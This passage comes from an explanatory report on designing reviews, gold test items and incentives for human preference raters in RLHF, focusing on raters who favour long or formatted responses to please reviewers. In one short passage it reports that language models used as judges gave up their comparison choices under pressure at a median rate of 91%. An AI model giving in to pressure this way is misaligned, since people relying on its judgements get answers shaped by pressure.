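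Some raters should see the original pair and others the same pair with the worse response padded. If 20% of the first group and 32% of the second choose the worse response, the edit accounts for the 12-point difference. Some of that could come from the rewriting itself, which may change the tone as well as the length. A third version, reworded but no longer than the original, would show how much. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used matched rewrites this way to isolate verbosity in reward models.

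Liu and colleagues also built a test set, Arena-StyleConflict, from existing response pairs. They started with a public dataset of votes on chatbots' answers and kept single-turn English questions that didn't involve code. They then sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter had preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

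Existing pairs avoid artificial text, but a vote against the longer response doesn't prove that it was worse. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, notes that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully. Selecting only pairs where the voter rejected the longer response therefore includes voters' mistakes. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of suitable pairs, and voters recognise the better response 75% of the time. They will correctly choose the shorter response in 30% of these pairs and wrongly choose it in another 15%. The longer response is better in a third of the selected pairs, so a rater with perfect judgement would agree with the votes only 67% of the time.

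Experts should therefore relabel such pairs before anyone uses them to test raters. The experts need enough time to look past the cue, because if they also prefer longer responses, they will discard the pairs that would have revealed the raters' preference for length.

### An example with two groups of raters

Suppose a team randomly divides 40 raters into two equal groups. Reviewers tell one group to value thoroughness and give the other no new advice. Both groups judge cue-conflict pairs before and after the message, and the longer response is worse in every pair. Each rater labels 20 pairs each time, which gives 400 labels per group in each round.

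| Group | Chose longer response before | Chose longer response after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told to value thoroughness | 42% | 54% | +12 points |
| No new advice | 41% | 43% | +2 points |

The second group's change reflects whatever affected everyone, such as practice or a slightly different batch of pairs. Subtracting it from the first group's change leaves 10 points.

If the labels were independent, the standard error of each percentage would be √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.5 points. Combining four cells would double that to about 5 points, so the 95% range for the difference would be roughly 0 to 20 points.

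But labels from the same rater tend to resemble one another. A standard correction, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to raters who share a workplace, multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels from one rater in a cell and ρ is the correlation between them. Comparing raters with their own earlier choices removes the effect of their lasting habits, so ρ only has to account for differences in how much raters change. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises to about 7 points. The range becomes about −4 to 24, which includes no effect.

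Adding raters would reduce the standard error more than collecting more labels from the same ones. Quadrupling the number of raters would lower it to about 3.5 points, while quadrupling the labels from each of the original 40 would lower it only to about 5.5.

If a larger trial confirmed the 10-point difference, the team could conclude that the message made raters choose long, inferior responses more often, but not that the raters wanted approval. Some may have sincerely taken "thorough" to mean "long". The message might also have changed the standard. If the developer now wants more detail, experts should relabel the pairs under the new guideline before anyone counts these choices as errors.

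Labels might even improve overall. In the earlier example, the longer response was better in 78% of the pairs in an ordinary batch. Suppose that, after the message, raters choose the longer response in 90% of those pairs, up from 80%. Accuracy across the whole batch then rises from 75% to 80%, despite the extra mistakes on the other 22%.

After the message, the team would have fewer wrong labels, but most of them would teach a reward model to favour length. Labels that wrongly favour the shorter response would fall from 15.6% to 7.8% of all labels, while those that wrongly favour the longer one would rise from 9.2% to 11.9%. The team can detect this change only if the test includes ordinary pairs as well as cue-conflict pairs.

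### Compare work that may be reviewed with work that won't be

To find out whether raters use a cue to please the reviewer, the team can vary whether raters expect a review. A random half of tasks would open with a notice that a reviewer may check the work, and the other half with a promise that nobody will. The vendor has to keep that promise, or raters will stop believing it. Experts can still label the same responses, and the team can compare averages across many raters without judging any individual's work.

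Comparing checked and unchecked tasks can reveal cue-following only if raters know beforehand which tasks will be checked. In an ordinary random audit, they don't know which tasks a reviewer will pick, so they have the same reason to follow cues in all of them. The checked and unchecked tasks would then look alike even if every rater was working for approval.

Review may also make people try harder, so the test again needs both kinds of pair. Suppose that expecting a review raises accuracy from 68% to 75% on pairs of equal length, but lowers it from 58% to 50% on cue-conflict pairs. Raters are then both working harder and relying more on length. If accuracy rises on both kinds, the review is simply improving the work. If raters follow length equally under both notices, they may believe that length indicates quality or they may use it to save time, and the test can't distinguish between these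 explanations.

Psychologists have run similar experiments with people who record behaviour. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code videos of mothers and children. They then told six students that nobody would check their work, six that the researchers would later check a random sample of about 20%, and six that checks would happen only in announced sessions. The researchers scored work from every session. Agreement with a reference coding dropped in all three groups as soon as training ended, by an average of 16%, and rose again only during the announced checks. The warning about random checks made no measurable difference, though a study with six people per group could easily have missed one.

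Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, likewise found that observers were less accurate between announced checks, and more accurate during them than they had been in training. In both studies, people did better work while they knew they were being checked, which suggests that not every effect of review is harmful. However, a score from an announced audit overstates the quality of the unaudited work.

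*Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973) describes behaviour closer to approval-seeking. Two assessors checked the same observers, each using a different version of the coding rules. The observers knew about only one assessor, and they agreed more with that one. The researchers concluded that the observers had shifted their criteria towards that assessor's. When the observers didn't know about either check, they agreed much less with both assessors.

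Researchers still guard against observers working differently when they know they are being checked. *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a study of teachers, used a second observer for at least 30% of sessions, chosen at random, and the main observer did not know which. This makes the checked sessions more typical of the rest. A labelling team can do the same, but to learn how the prospect of review affects raters, it would also need to promise them that some of their work won't be reviewed.

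The notices must also be assigned at random. If the vendor reviews mostly sensitive or difficult tasks, a difference between reviewed and unreviewed work may come entirely from the prompts.

### Assign raters to reviewers at random

The experiment with two assessors is a good reason to run the trial proposed earlier, which randomly assigns raters to reviewers with different tastes. The team first measures the reviewers' habits from choices they make before seeing any rater's label, then checks whether raters move towards their own reviewer. Suppose reviewer X has a length coefficient of 0.6, reviewer Y has one of 0.1, and raters start at about 0.3. After two months, X's raters average 0.42 and Y's average 0.28 on the same set of pairs. The two groups of raters differ by 0.14 and the reviewers by 0.5, so the raters have taken on about 28% of the reviewers' difference.

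Two reviewers are too few to support a general conclusion. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, a professor and two graduate students each trained a third of the observers, and the professor's observers were less reliable. The researchers wanted to study the effect of status, but with only one professor, they couldn't separate it from the effect of that person's teaching. With a dozen or more reviewers, the team could test whether raters' shifts generally follow reviewers' habits.

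Because the assignment is random, a new guideline or a change in the prompts should affect every group about equally, as long as all raters draw tasks from the same pool. If experts share a preference for longer responses, that also matters less, because the main comparison is between one reviewer's raters and another's.

Raters who move towards their reviewer's judgements may still be improving, because a rater with a good reviewer ought to do so. If raters are learning the proper standard, most groups should move closer to the blind experts and to one another, whereas the groups will drift apart if raters are learning their reviewers' personal tastes. Cue-conflict pairs can settle doubtful cases, since a rater who has learned sound judgement from a reviewer will still reject the padded answer.

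Raters can also pick up habits from one another. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, partners agreed with each other more than with members of other pairs, even when they received no feedback. If all of reviewer X's raters share a chat room, a preference that started with one of them could be mistaken for X's influence. The team can avoid this by assigning reviewers to raters individually, so that each chat group includes raters with different reviewers.

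Some raters could lose work only because they were assigned a strict reviewer by chance, so the vendor should compensate them for any lost pay once the trial ends. Telling raters beforehand that the verdicts don't count would remove the incentive the team wants to study.

Halfway through, the team could also assign a new reviewer to a random half of the raters. If these raters start to favor what the new reviewer favors within a few weeks, neither their lasting tastes nor a better grasp of quality can easily explain the shift. If they keep choosing what the old reviewer favored, they may have come to believe those choices are right, and changing the reviewer alone won't correct their labels.

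## How to design reviews that judge the choice itself

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats expert review as the industry's usual way to control the quality of preference labels. An expert's verdict can depend on whether they see the rater's choice first, so a vendor has to design the review as well as hire good reviewers.

### Choosing before seeing the rater's choice

Exam boards have studied this problem for decades. In a 1979 experiment by Murphy, two senior examiners re-marked exam scripts. Their marks differed from the originals by 2.74 marks on average when they could see the original marks and comments, and by 5.51 when they couldn't. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) describes this and several later studies with the same pattern. (Ofqual regulates exams in England.)

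Reviewers who see the first mark clearly lean towards it, but they may still be more accurate than those who mark blind, since the first marker's notes can point out something they would have missed. Ofqual had 32 senior examiners re-mark 280 scripts in different ways, and used the average of the blind marks as its estimate of the right mark. Of the original marks, 74% were within two marks of that estimate. Pairs of examiners who marked blind and then agreed on a mark by phone did best, at 86%. Examiners who could see the original mark were a few percentage points behind, and single examiners marking blind did somewhat worse.

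Ofqual compared the blind marks with an average that included them, which should have helped both the single blind examiners and the pairs. The single examiners' poor results are therefore fairly convincing, but the pairs' small lead is less convincing because it may come partly from this advantage.

One blind label is a weak basis for a verdict. The rater and reviewer in the earlier example, who were each right 80% of the time, disagreed on 32% of pairs, and the reviewer was wrong in half of those disagreements. A vendor that counted every mismatch as the rater's error would be wrong about half of them.

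It makes more sense for the reviewer to record their own choice before seeing the rater's choice and justification, and only then give a verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, had annotators make their own judgement before seeing a language model's answer. The model had sometimes detected details that people overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian".

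A blind label stops the rater's justification from shaping the reviewer's first opinion, but it doesn't change the reviewer's own tastes. A reviewer who likes headings will still favor responses that have them when labeling blind.

The main objection to blind labeling is the time it takes. A careful blind label takes about as long as the original rating, which was 12 minutes in the earlier example, but a reviewer who covers five raters has 2.4 minutes per task. That reviewer could either skim every task or label one in five blind.

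Suppose blind labels provide the "better audit" from the earlier example, which approved careful work 85% of the time and cue-following 50% of the time. If reviewers checked a fifth of tasks this way, a careful rater would get 3 rejections per 100 tasks and a cue follower would get 10. If they skimmed every task instead, the careful rater would get 15 and the cue follower 22. The gap is 7 in both cases, so the incentive to be careful is the same, but the careful rater gets far fewer rejections with the blind labels. The drawback is that nobody rereads the other four-fifths of the labels, so the mistakes in them stay in the data.

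### Separating the choice from the justification

A reviewer who gives one overall mark can let a good justification make up for a bad choice. Wu's experiment shows how easily this could happen, since people defended responses they had rejected and their justifications looked normal. The reviewer should therefore score the choice separately, and only that score should affect the rater's standing.

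The justification is still worth reading, mainly to check whether its claims are true. A reviewer can confirm that "A warns about blood pressure tablets and B doesn't", but can't easily check "B is more thorough". Checking specific claims adds perhaps a minute to each review. If the justification is scored separately and hardly counts, raters may stop taking care over it, and reviewers may then miss things it would have pointed out.

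Comparing the choice with a blind label holds raters accountable for the result. A vendor can also hold them accountable for how they reached it, by asking about their reasoning or recording how they worked. Both kinds of accountability have weaknesses. Tetlock and Boettger's students, who had to explain their reasoning, gave more weight to irrelevant facts, while Taplin and Reid's observers, who answered for their results, did better only during announced checks. Neither experiment compared the two kinds, so neither shows which is better for preference labels.

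The timing of the demand and what the rater knows about the audience may matter more. Tetlock told Beck in an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that for accountability to make people think more self-critically, they must expect, before they decide, to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know. They also mustn't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said most other forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

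A vendor could get close to these conditions by telling raters at the start that a reviewer they can't identify may check the task. Raters would note the main strength and main fault of each response before choosing, and would not have to defend their choice in writing afterwards. The reviewer could check these notes, which raters would have written before they had a choice to defend.

Some evidence about process is also useful because evidence about results builds up slowly. If reviewers checked a fifth of the work, a rater who completes five tasks an hour would receive one blind check an hour. After 100 hours, an agreement rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of nine percentage points.

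*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of responses. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. A coach could use such records to start a conversation with a rater, but they would be a poor basis for scoring raters. A rater may go back and forth only because the two responses are close in quality, and if a vendor rewarded rereading, raters would soon scroll back through the text without reading it.

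### Recording a defensible disagreement

Reviewers need a way to disagree with a rater without calling the rater wrong. Exam boards in England have had a rule for this since 2016. They must correct wrong marks but should not replace one legitimate mark with another (Ofqual, 2019).

Ofqual had earlier tested a numerical version of the rule, which ignored a reviewer's mark if it was within two or three marks of the original. This made the results less accurate than ordinary review, probably because it threw out real corrections along with differences of opinion. Ignoring every disagreement where a reviewer thinks one response is only "slightly better" would have the same fault. Leaving the decision to examiners seems to have worked better. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reports that, in a sample of changed marks, examiners had followed the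 new rule in a clear majority of cases.

A reviewer also has to say what kind of disagreement it is. Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses* (2018), had groups of examiners discuss 120 exam answers that had received conflicting marks. The researchers could place every answer in at least one of four categories, which apply to preference labels as follows:

- *Procedural error*: the rater used the wrong guideline or skipped part of the task.
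- *Attentional error*: the rater missed something, such as the absence of a warning.
- *Inferential uncertainty*: the user's request has more than one reasonable reading.
- *Definitional uncertainty*: the guidelines don't settle what counts as better, for instance whether detail matters more than brevity.

Reviews should count only errors of procedure or attention against a rater. The form below applies this rule to an invented example. A user writes, "I'm in a restaurant and I've spilled red wine on my wool jumper. What should I do?" Response A tells the user in three sentences to blot the stain, dab it with cold water and wash the jumper later. Response B gives ten steps under headings, including using wool detergent and drying the jumper flat. The rater chose A.

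| Step | What the reviewer records | The wine stain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before seeing the rater's work | Choice, strength of preference and the fact that decided it | B is slightly better, because it covers the whole job |
| 2. After seeing the choice and justification | Whether the rater's claims are true, and any change of mind | True: "The user is in a restaurant and has no detergent." Reviewer now undecided |
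| 3. Reason for the disagreement | One of the four categories, and who made any error | Inferential: the user may want help only for now, or for later as well |
| 4. Verdict on the choice | Agreed, error or defensible | Defensible, so it doesn't affect the rater's record |
| 5. Verdict on the justification | Supported or unsupported | Supported |
| 6. Comment to the rater | Facts about the request and the responses | "A fits the restaurant. B also helps once the user gets home." |

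The reviewer can't edit step 1 later, so the vendor can see how often justifications change reviewers' minds, and in which direction. In an ordinary review, the reviewer might have commented "not thorough enough", and this rater might have chosen the longer answer next time. If the user had asked what to do "right now", the reviewer would have had to record their own attentional error, and A would have remained the only label.

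For the wine stain, the vendor should keep both labels. One label for A and one for B train the reward model towards giving the responses equal scores, which is reasonable for a close pair. Changing the A label to B would train it to score B clearly higher.

Raters could abuse the "defensible" verdict by always picking the longer response in doubtful cases. So the vendor should count how often each rater's defensible disagreements favor the longer response, and compare that rate with how often careful judges favor it on similar pairs.

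Disagreements over definitions are a reason to rewrite the guidelines, but more precise wording can create new cues for raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a scoring guide that originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The new version required the right concept and two supporting details. Such changes raised agreement between scorers by up to 30%, but they also made the standard easier to check at a glance, because scorers can simply count the details.

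### Consensus meetings

When a blind label doesn't settle a disagreement, the obvious next step is to discuss it. The sociologist Casilli has said that consensus meetings can improve accuracy, despite the Google rater's complaint about domineering colleagues. Ofqual's study offers some support for both views. Its most accurate marks came from pairs of examiners who talked, but one examiner warned of "a more forceful personality having potentially undue influence".

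Rank may matter as much as personality. In the meetings that Morin and colleagues observed, biology examiners openly defended marks that differed from the principal examiner's, while English examiners were often reluctant to admit to a different mark unless it was close to the principal's. The researchers attributed this to the open-endedness of English answers, which in effect makes the principal's judgment the standard. Preference rating is more like marking English, so a lead reviewer who speaks first may never hear the raters' objections.

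The simplest protection is to have everyone write down a choice before the meeting. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, two experts labelled each record and gave their reasons without seeing each other's decisions, then discussed their differences until they agreed. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) told its second annotator not to discuss the items until both had finished, and numbered the two sheets differently so that "row 12" was a different item on each. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, advise against any collaboration between annotators on subjective tasks because it introduces bias.

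If a vendor allows discussion, it can limit the damage by keeping the labels from before the meeting and accepting "no agreement" as a result. It can also record whose view prevails. If two people settle 20 disagreements and each is equally likely to win, the probability that one of them wins 17 or more is about 0.3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for such a result, but the winner may simply be the better judge. Blind labels from a third person would help show whether they are.

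A low number of changes is just as hard to interpret. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on software with visual interfaces, reviewers examined 110 entries on which two annotations differed and changed only 17 of the primary annotations. The primary annotator may usually have been right, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to overrule them.

OpenAI's early work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, is the best-documented case of researchers working closely with preference raters. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters before writing the full instructions. Later, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers occasionally did the same task to measure agreement. Raters agreed with researchers on about 73% of the training comparisons. On pairs where the team could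 take the majority of three raters, doing so raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs.

OpenAI's researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgement, so raters had to learn the researchers' taste. A company whose chatbot serves millions of people can't define quality that way, and close contact with its staff could teach raters the staff's taste rather than the users'. Even in OpenAI's project, leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, so agreement was a limited guide to the value of a rater's work.

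### Assigning and checking reviewers

A reviewer who goes through one person's work in a single batch soon forms an opinion of that person. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), this opinion helps the reviewer give rounded feedback, but it can also lead them to miss a trusted annotator's mistakes or judge someone else too harshly. A vendor can split the work between randomly assigned reviewers, who give the verdicts without knowing the rater's name, and a regular coach, who looks for patterns and has no say in the score.

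Rotation also makes it harder for raters to predict what the next reviewer will prefer. In the earlier algebra, working for approval added 0.67 to the weight a rater gave to a hint about the reviewer's opinion. If rotation raised the hint's error variance from 1 to 9, the added weight would fall to 0.29. Rotation helps in this way only to the extent that reviewers' tastes differ. If all of them like long answers, the rater still learns to favor long answers.

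Careful raters also receive contradictory verdicts when reviewers differ too much. Ofqual's examiners all had instructions to review the original marking and change it only if they couldn't justify it. Yet 12 of the 31 who answered a questionnaire agreed that they basically re-marked everything and gave the candidate the new mark, while another 12 disagreed. A form that fixes the order of the steps should reduce this variation, but reviewers will still need practice on the same pairs before they rotate.

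Reviewers need checking too, preferably by someone who labels the same pair without seeing either earlier choice. The sample has to include pairs on which the rater and reviewer agreed, because with preference labels this is the only way to catch a habit they share. Tseng and colleagues also recommend checking some agreed items as well as disputed ones. The number of successful appeals is a bad measure of a reviewer, because a reviewer could reduce it to zero by approving everything.

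The final check should go to people who know the subject, have enough time, and don't depend on the lead reviewer for work. A pharmacist could check the ibuprofen question, for example. More layers of review won't solve the problem if each layer tries to please the one above.

### How much to tell the rater

Secrecy can protect an audit but still be unfair to the people being audited. Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors are told, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI". The document Cox obtained gives a sensible reason: people can hide AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for. The document also requires reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

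Keeping the signs of AI use secret also harms some honest raters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly accuse 3% of the others. They would accuse 40 guilty people and about 28 innocent ones. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited issues with the "authenticity" of their work. An innocent rater would find it hard to answer such a charge. The vendor could keep the signs secret from raters but have reviewers write down their evidence for a second reviewer, who would hear any appeal. This might add ten minutes to each accusation, which is little compared with losing a job.

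Vendors have less reason to keep the grounds for a rejection secret when they review preference labels than when they check for AI use. Everyone knows that contractors may not use AI, and only the signs of a breach are secret. But when a reviewer rejects a rater's choice between two responses, the reasons are often the standard that the rater has to learn. The vendor needs to hide only the reviewer's personal taste.

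| Feedback | What an honest rater gains | What a rater seeking approval can learn | Likely reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasons, including the reviewer's general preferences | Can improve and appeal | The reviewer's tastes | 4 minutes per error |
| Reasons about these two responses only | Can improve and appeal on the facts | What the reviewer noticed in this pair | 3 minutes per error |
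| Delayed feedback that combines several reviewers' comments | Learns about repeated faults, but may go on making them meanwhile | Little about any one reviewer | 1 minute per error |
| Worked examples that vary the cue | Sees when length or formatting helps and when it doesn't | That the cue is unreliable | 2 hours per set, shared by all raters |

It seems best for reviewers to give raters reasons about the responses by default. This is close to what Tseng and colleagues recommend, which is to return faulty work promptly with a written explanation that cites specific rules or examples. If a reviewer's explanation goes beyond the guidelines, the vendor should consider changing them. Otherwise, that reviewer's raters will follow a rule that nobody else has seen.

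Delaying feedback makes it harder for raters to connect a choice with a particular reviewer's reaction, but it also loses some of the benefit that ETS found when it gave new essay scorers immediate feedback. Delayed feedback works better for general comments on style than for corrections of factual mistakes.

Worked examples are the only option that directly teaches raters when a cue fails. A set could contain four pairs, with the longer response better in two and worse in the other two, and with headings balanced the same way. Raters who studied the set would see that length doesn't predict which response is better. They might then conclude that length never matters, so the notes should explain what the extra words did for the user in each pair. Experts need to choose the pairs and agree on the answers, but if that takes two hours, a vendor with 1,000 raters spends only about seven seconds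 per rater.

### The cost in reviewer time

The table shows the estimated time the main choices take for 100 rated pairs, assuming that a blind label takes 12 minutes and that reviewers disagree with raters on 32% of pairs. Settling a disagreement is assumed to take another 12 minutes, either for a third blind label or for two people to talk for six minutes each, about the time Ofqual's examiners needed per script.

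| Task | Reviewer minutes |
|---|---:|
| Blind labels on 20 pairs | 240 |
| Checking 20 justifications separately | 20 |
| Settling about 6 disagreements | 77 |
| Classifying and explaining them | 19 |
| A second blind label on one pair, to check the reviewer | 12 |
| Total | 368 |

Skimming all 100 pairs would take 240 minutes, and the new design would take about 50% longer. At $50 an hour, the extra 128 minutes would cost about $107, compared with $1,000 for the raters' own work on those pairs. Random assignment adds little work beyond scheduling. A vendor with no extra money could keep every part of the design but reduce the number of blind labels from 20 to 13.

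It's uncertain how much blind labels would improve accuracy. *Review of double marking research*, a 2014 Ofqual report, found strong evidence from the 1940s to the 1980s that two markers are more reliable than one. The few studies from the following decades found only a slight gain, which might not justify the cost. But these studies tested whether double marking improves the marks. They didn't test whether it changes what markers try to do, and that effect is the main reason to use blind labels with raters who may be working for approval.

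### Models as reviewers

A language model could cheaply label every pair blind. OpenAI's contractors aren't allowed to do this on their own initiative, since the document Cox obtained bars reviewers from using any AI, even Grammarly or translation tools. But a vendor could build a model into the audit.

For *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts labelled with the features they mention, researchers had a language model relabel all 5,440 records in a verification set and compared its labels with those of 44 annotator identities. They had decided beforehand to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people. That rule flagged nobody, because too few people had labelled the same records. The researchers then manually reviewed every affected record from two identities that had agreed poorly with the model alone, and removed both after confirming that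 they had misread the task. The errors included linking "Alarm" to both a power socket and a steering wheel.

The model was good at finding gross mistakes in a task with fairly clear answers. Close preference pairs are harder to judge, and models have their own biases. The researchers replaced the 30 bad records with the model's labels, which was reasonable for car parts. Doing the same with preference labels would pass the model's bias toward length or formatting on to the reward model.

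Models can also give in to pressure. Wu had 13 models compare responses, then pushed them to change their choices. The median rate of giving in was 91%, although many of the same models reliably corrected a calm false statement about what they had chosen. Today's best models are newer than the ones Wu tested and may resist pressure better. Still, a reviewing model should record its choice before it receives the rater's justification, and a person should hear any appeal.

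Raters can probably learn a fixed model's preferences more easily than those of a changing group of people. Suppose the model picks the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time. A rater would need about 25 verdicts on such pairs to distinguish the pattern clearly from chance. If a group of reviewers picked the longer response 60% of the time on average, the rater would need about 100. Raters can also compare notes on a model that judges all of them, and if it is publicly available, they can test it themselves without risking a rejection. Human reviewers lose the advantage of being harder to predict if they share the model's preference, and a vendor can reduce that advantage by changing models.

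The safest use for a model is to find labels that people should check again. If a vendor sends reviewers only the pairs on which rater and model disagree, though, raters have a reason to agree with the model. Reviewers can correct any label the model flags, but a rater's score should come only from pairs that the vendor picked at random and a person labelled blind.

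## Test items, agreement scores and bonuses

A vendor can also score raters without having a reviewer judge their work. It can include gold items, which are test items with known answers, or check how often raters agree with one another, and it can pay a bonus for a good score. Raters then have no particular reviewer to please, but they may still find it easier to earn a good score by following a cue than by reading the responses.

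### How raters respond to a bonus

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats gold items as part of a contract. The company announces a test, and the rater decides how much care to take. The company then estimates that care from the rater's answers to n gold items. Every rater gets a base wage, and those who pass also get a bonus.

Raters can take less care when a test is longer, so lengthening it may remove luck from the result more slowly than it would if their care stayed the same. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. A rater who is right 88% of the time passes a 20-item test about 92% of the time. The same rater would pass a 100-item test about 99% of the time, and could let their accuracy fall to 85% and still pass 93% of the time.

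The company can raise the pass mark to keep accuracy at 88%, but some careful raters will then fail through bad luck again, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. The company therefore always does worse than it would if it could observe the rater's care directly. Liu and colleagues proved that, with the best pass-or-fail bonus, this loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 20 gold items to 80 would divide the loss by about 2.4.

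Four of the same researchers compared other contracts in *How Humans Help LLMs*. If pay rises steadily with the test score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase in gold items would divide it by 4. No contract can improve on that rate. These results hold for long tests and don't determine how large the bonus should be. They also depend on raters disliking risk. In theory, one gold item would be enough for a rater who cared only about average pay.

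In both papers, raters who take less care answer more randomly. That is a fair description of carelessness, but a rater who always picks the longer response isn't answering at random. The results therefore don't show how well gold items work against raters who rely on cues such as length.

### What makes a good gold item

Liu and colleagues conclude from their theory that a gold item should have a highly certain answer, and that it should look like the ordinary items and come from the same mix of tasks.

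A company needs fewer test items to identify careless raters when careful people mostly agree on the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful people split 75 to 25 over which response in a pair is better. A careful rater would then agree with an expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who flipped a coin would agree 50% of the time. The company would need about 4,100 such pairs to distinguish a rater who takes care over every task from one who does so on 80% of tasks and flips a coin on the rest, with a 5% risk of error either way. If careful people split 95 to 5, it would need about 190.

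*How Humans Help LLMs* made a similar estimate from real preference data. On three of its four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked items per rater. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so weekly checks on that scale would be hard to afford.

To find clear items cheaply, Liu and colleagues suggest taking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, then having experts remove any doubtful ones. They tried this on six datasets. In most of them, the reward model's preferences matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

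They tested the second criterion with 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. The participants knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on an attention check. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. Half of the participants saw gold items that looked like the other pairs, while the other half saw the same items with an added line telling them which response to select.

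| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other pairs: got both gold items right | Accuracy on other pairs: missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looked like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised items separated good raters from poor ones more clearly, but each person labelled only seven other pairs, so the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made people more careful. In both gold items, the safer response began by discouraging the request, so a rater could have passed without reading past the first sentence.

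### Balancing gold items against cues

Suppose a vendor gives each rater 20 gold items drawn from a large pool and sets a pass mark of 16. One rater judges carefully and is right 88% of the time. Another always picks the longer response.

| Rater | Passes if the longer response is right in 70% of the pool | Passes if it is right in 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judges carefully | 92% | 92% |
| Always picks the longer response | 24% | Under 1% |

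With the first pool, about one in four raters who ignore quality would pass. A vendor could easily end up with such a pool, because longer responses often are better. Selecting items by a reward model's certainty could make the imbalance worse. In the earlier example of a reward model that had learned to favour length, a good long response led by 1.66 points and a good short one by only 0.58. The model would give the good response a probability of 84% in the first pair and 64% in the second, so this method would mostly select pairs in which the longer response wins. Experts who then remove doubtful items can't add back the missing pairs in which the shorter response wins.

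The vendor should balance each rater's set of test items as well as the pool. If the longer response is better in exactly ten of the 20 items, a rater who always picks the longer response scores ten. The other ten items, where the longer response is worse, are cue-conflict pairs for length.

The vendor also has to balance length and formatting together. Of the 20 items, the better response should be both longer and more heavily formatted in five, neither in five, only longer in five, and only more formatted in five. Any rule based on these two features alone will then get ten items right. Adding a third feature doubles the number of combinations from four to eight, so a vendor can balance only a few features this way. If the vendor doesn't balance tone, and the more confident response is the better one in 80% of the pool, a rater who always picks the more confident response will pass 63%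 of the time.

Careful raters may find a balanced test set harder than their ordinary work. Suppose they are right on 92% of pairs where the longer response is better and 78% of the others. If the longer response is better in 70% of ordinary pairs, their accuracy is 88% in ordinary work and 85% on the balanced set. Only 83% of careful raters would then reach a pass mark of 16 out of 20. If the pass mark is lowered to 15, 94% of them pass, and a rater who always picks the longer response still fails with a score of 10.

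Balancing also reduces the bonus that the vendor has to offer. In the earlier example of time and penalties, careful judgement took 8 minutes more per task than following cues, or 800 minutes more over 100 tasks. If only the bonus depends on the test, it must be worth at least 800 minutes of earnings divided by the difference in pass rates between the two approaches. That is about 19.6 hours of earnings with the first pool and 14.6 hours with the balanced one. Careful judgement on the whole batch takes 20 hours, so a bonus alone would be an expensive incentive, and much of the incentive would have to come from the prospect of keeping the job.

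Paying for each correct gold item would avoid the sudden loss of pay just below a pass mark. But with the first pool, a rater who always picked the longer response would average 14 correct answers, against 17.6 for a careful rater, and would earn 80% as much as the careful one. A vendor could instead pay only for correct answers beyond the tenth, so that a rater who always picked the longer response would earn nothing on an exactly balanced set.

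Even a well-balanced set of gold items will miss raters who go by length only when a pair is close. Gold items have clear answers, so these raters judge them properly and pass as often as anyone else. Adding close pairs would make the answer key depend on the experts' taste and fail some good raters. Gold items are therefore best for catching raters who hardly read at all. The vendor still needs blind expert labels on ordinary pairs to learn how raters judge close ones.

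### Showing raters the answer

Vendors usually don't show raters their results on gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested *visible gold*, a method that shows workers the correct answer as soon as they finish a gold item. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in photographs that contained up to 14 faces. The researchers scored how closely the boxes matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and counted a missed face as zero.

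| Method | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary pay, no visible gold | 73.7 |
| Pay proportional to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay, with a later bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
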